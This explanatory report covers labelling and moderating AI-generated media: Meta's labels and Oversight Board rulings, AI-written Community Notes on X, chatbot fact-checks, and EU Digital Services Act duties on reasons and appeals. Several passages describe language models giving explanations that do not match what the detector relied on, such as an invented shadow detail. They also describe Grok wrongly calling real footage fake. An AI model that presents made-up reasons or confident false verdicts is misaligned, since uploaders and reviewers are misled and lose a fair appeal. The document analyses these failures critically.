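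The metadata were often accurate, since an AI tool had been used on the file. But many readers took "Made with AI" to mean that AI had generated the scene. Changing the wording removed this false implication but made the label less informative. TechSpot describes complaints that the new notices were too vague or too easy to miss.

A short written explanation on the label could help when the metadata record an edit, such as the photographer using an AI tool to remove an object from the background. Anyone with the file can check that explanation against the metadata. A language model that guessed at the edit from the finished picture might describe one that never happened. The uploader also needs a quick way to correct the label, because editing software sometimes writes misleading metadata.

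### What the Oversight Board decided

The "Made with AI" label came partly from an earlier ruling by Meta's Oversight Board. A Facebook user had edited a clip of President Joe Biden giving his granddaughter an "I voted" sticker so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) reports that the Board let the video stay up because it did not break Meta's narrow rule, but urged the company to label such material. Meta then moved towards labelling, and its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* reports that 82 percent of more than 23,000 people surveyed in 13 countries favoured warnings on AI content that shows people saying things they never said.

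The Board soon criticised how Meta applied the new labels. In June 2025 it called Meta's handling of manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for ‘incoherent’ handling of AI-manipulated content*. It asked Meta to put the same label on every copy of a manipulated recording, which Meta agreed to do in part. In November 2025 it reviewed a manipulated protest video about Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Board allowed the video to stay but said Meta should have labelled it.

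The system's clearest failure came during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page with 161,000 followers, which presented itself as a news source, posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings as live footage from Haifa. Six users reported it nine times in total. Meta's software did not send it to a human reviewer, and although a classifier put it in the fact-checkers' queue that day, nobody checked it. The video received more than 700,000 views. Meta's policy staff examined it only after the Board took the case, by which time they thought it was too late for a label to matter.

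In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that the video should have carried a High Risk AI label. It did not require removal, because it thought the video was unlikely to lead to violence and a label was less intrusive. Some members thought a label was not enough during a war and wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts as well.

A moderator could have found good evidence without a detector. The video showed unrealistic white birds, and the news agency AFP had already identified a nearly identical video as AI-generated. An AI-written explanation that pointed to the birds would have been useful because anyone could have checked it in seconds. The video disappeared because the Board's questions led Meta to investigate the page administrators' accounts and disable three of them for violations including misrepresenting identity and artificially boosting engagement.

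The Board also made seven recommendations. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated on 7 August 2026, lists the company's responses.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Write a separate rule on AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous misinformation | Already does this |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |
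| Use the High Risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Show Content Credentials to users wherever they exist | Partly accepted, in progress |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to output from Meta's own AI tools | Partly accepted, in progress |
| Invest in better detection tools | Partly accepted, complete |

"Complete" means Meta has finished the part it agreed to do. The Board set a stricter test for the detection tools, which Meta would have to meet by publishing data on their performance by language and country. Those data would help a moderator or a court far more than an announcement that the tools had improved.

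In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Board co-chair Khaled Mansour called Meta's refusal to write a separate rule a missed opportunity and noted that a few earlier recommendations had stayed "under feasibility assessment" for more than two years. He also acknowledged that Meta had at least partly carried out 75 percent of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

Two rulings on 17 September 2026 were harsher. One concerned a fabricated video that made a Labour councillor in Scotland appear to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person both reported it and appealed, but no human at Meta looked at it until the Board raised the case. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the company thought the video did not merit a label because it seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to deceive people. In its own *AI Video Faking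 UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees.

Members of the Board disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most favoured a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label, and another would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few labels.

The other ruling concerned a young health campaigner. Someone had altered her television interview so that she appeared to hold an official post and to eat junk food while giving dietary advice. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company had left the video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated images did not cover fabricated conduct. The Board overturned that decision too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally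 inadequate* that the Board called the rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases. Meta had 60 days to respond.

Meta and the Board disagreed about whether the councillor video was hateful or misleading and whether Meta's rules should protect the campaigner, but not about whether the two videos were real. Even a perfect detector with a perfectly faithful explanation would not have settled either disagreement. Better detection would matter more when a platform mistakenly labels or removes genuine footage. The Board's cases on manipulated media have mostly concerned fakes that Meta left up or unlabelled, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

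### Community Notes written by AI

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and moved to a system modelled on X's Community Notes. On X, volunteers write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post if enough raters with different political views find it helpful.

A July 2025 report by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, covered by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90 percent of Community Notes on X were never published. Published notes took 14 days on average to appear, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A false video of an attack reaches most of its audience long before then.

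AI has made Community Notes on X much easier to write. X began letting automated accounts submit them in July 2025. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026. AI drafts a note when a contributor requests one, then revises it as people rate it or suggest changes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026 and found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 percent of them.

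The quality of these notes is disputed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including those from 24 active AI accounts. Its *New R Street Study* reported that the AI writers had outperformed humans. Columbia Journalism Review reported more cautiously that human raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, and that quality varied with how each developer had built the bot. Helpfulness ratings record volunteers' opinions of a note, so they are only indirect evidence of its accuracy.

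That weakness matters particularly for notes about whether media is genuine. Requiring agreement between people of different political views helps filter out partisan notes, but left-wing and right-wing raters can both fail to recognise a good deepfake. In the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, people judging videos did worse than chance. Raters can check a note that links to an earlier copy of a video or to another photographer's picture of the same scene, but they have little way to check one whose only evidence is a claim that the lighting is inconsistent.

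Columbia Journalism Review cites research showing that posts with a visible note received fewer reposts and likes. Martin Saveski, a colleague of the lead researcher, says that a note reduces engagement more the sooner it appears. Faster AI notes could therefore limit the spread of fakes, but mistaken ones could suppress real footage just as quickly.

In interviews for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), 29 professional fact-checkers described community notes and AI note writers as tools that could support their work but not replace it. AI could sensibly search for earlier copies of the media and draft the note, while a person opens the links before publication.

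### Asking a chatbot whether a post is real

Many users skip the notes and ask Grok under the post. Grok made its errors about the café video, Bondi Beach and the Glasgow fire in public replies, which other people could read and repeat.

Chatbots often check a video by searching for news of the event, but reports that an event happened don't show that a particular video of it is real. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack took place, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board. A chatbot that called the video real because it found reports of the attack would probably have been wrong. Grok made the reverse mistake when it treated a lack of news reports as evidence that Netanyahu's café visit had not happened.

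AI-written notes can make chatbot answers harder to evaluate because Grok sometimes cites community notes as evidence. If an AI account writes a note and volunteers approve it because it sounds plausible, the note and Grok's reply may both rest on the same unchecked AI output. Users can check the claim by opening the source the note cites.

If a platform removes a post in the European Union, the uploader has a right to be given reasons and to appeal. Those rights do not apply when the chatbot Grok replies that the post is fake, even if thousands of people believe the reply, because the reply alone does not restrict the post.

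### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. Its Article 17 requires a company that hosts other people's content to give the uploader a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a post or limits its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the company's rules. The statement must include:

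- the action taken, and how long it will last if that is relevant;
- the facts and circumstances that the company relied on;
- any use of automated tools to find the post or make the decision;
- the law or rule involved, and why the post breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The duty clearly covers removing a post and demoting it, which means showing it to fewer people. It is less clear whether the duty covers a label that does not affect reach. The European Commission's public database of these statements has a category for labelled content, which suggests that platforms should at least consider giving reasons for labels too.

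Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be made solely by automated means. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. No human reviewed either appeal about the Scottish councillor's video, and she could have used this right if she had lived in the EU. Very small companies are generally exempt from this part of the Act.

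If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the person take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. People can also go to court. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. That time limit is reasonable for a photographer's mislabelled portfolio, but much too slow for footage of a recent air strike.

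Article 15 also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation tools are and how often they may be wrong. A platform that estimates its error rate from successful appeals can understate it. Suppose it restricts all 54,250 posts that the sensitive detector flagged, and 5 percent of the people whose genuine posts it restricted appeal successfully. It would reverse about 2,500 decisions, an apparent error rate of about 5 percent, although 92 percent of its decisions were wrong. To estimate the real rate, it would have to check a random sample of the restricted posts, including those that nobody appealed.

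### Whether a generated paragraph counts as reasons

Suppose a platform stops recommending a witness's video and sends her a paragraph saying that the shadow under a man's chin looks unnatural. The paragraph is specific and easy to read, but Article 17 also requires the platform to tell her which rule it applied, that it used automation to decide, and how she can appeal. The platform could add this information in a standard form.

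The shadow is a more serious problem. Article 17 requires the platform to state the facts it relied on in its decision. If the detector reacted to the blurred background and a language model added the shadow afterwards, the platform did not rely on the shadow. On this reading, an unfaithful explanation fails the legal duty even if the shadow does look odd. The witness may also spend her appeal discussing the lamp above the man's head instead of explaining that her messaging app compressed the video.

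A platform could answer that the Act asks only for reasons as precise as is "reasonably possible", and nobody can fully explain a neural network's score. That is a fair reason for giving a short explanation, but it does not excuse giving a false one. The platform could write:

"On 3 November, software scored this video 0.97 for AI generation, above the limit of 0.95. No person has reviewed it. The platform has stopped recommending the video under the rule on deceptive media. You can complain for free until 3 May, and sending the original file from your phone would help. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court."

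This notice contains no forensic detail, but everything in it comes from the platform's records. Software can fill in a template like this without a language model. The notice should not present 0.97 as a 97 percent chance that the video is fake.

Platforms may worry that detailed reasons will teach forgers how to avoid detection. They can reasonably refuse to show the uploader a map of which features affected the score, but they should give it to the staff who handle the complaint and to any dispute body. Otherwise reviewers will have only the uploader's video and the same unsupported explanation.

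Human review of an appeal helps only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion. A reviewer who reads the paragraph, glances at the chin and clicks "uphold" probably adds nothing. Like a forensic examiner, the reviewer should form a view from the video and the uploader's evidence before opening the detector's output. At ten minutes each, the 2,500 complaints in the example would take about 415 hours, and a platform that cannot pay for that should restrict fewer posts.

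### Matching the action to the evidence

The right response depends on what the platform knows about the file, how many people are seeing it, and how much harm a mistake would cause.

| Situation | Suitable action | Use of the AI-written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata show that AI made or edited a file | Label it automatically, in words that match the record | None needed |
| A detector flags a post that few people have seen | Ask the uploader for the original or for a disclosure | Keep it internal |
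| A detector flags a fast-spreading post about a war, election or emergency | Have a person check it within hours; limit recommendations meanwhile only if the detector rarely flags similar genuine footage | A list of details to check |
| Many users report a post and attach chatbot text | Check any specific claims once, and don't count the reports as votes | A lead |
| A reviewer finds independent evidence of fabrication | Add a prominent label and reduce reach, with a link to the evidence | Replace it with the evidence |
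| A post breaks another rule whether or not it is genuine | Remove it under that rule | Irrelevant |
| Evidence shows that a restricted post is genuine | Restore it, remove the label and tell people who saw the warning | Keep it to investigate the error |

Some removal decisions, such as those about sexualised deepfakes, should not depend on a detector. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had no indication that a near-nude AI video showed a real person, because she had not reported it. In a June 2026 decision, the Board treated AI impersonation of this kind as non-consensual by default. A moderator does not need to wait for software to decide whether such footage is genuine, since publishing an intimate video without consent harms the woman in it whether it is real or fabricated.

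Mistakenly removing disputed news footage can also destroy evidence, because the platform may have the earliest surviving copy if the witness has lost her phone. Before removing a video, the platform should save the uploaded file with its metadata, the upload time and the detector's full output, under strict access rules. If the video later reaches a court, an examiner will need that file much more than the AI explanation that persuaded a moderator to remove the video.
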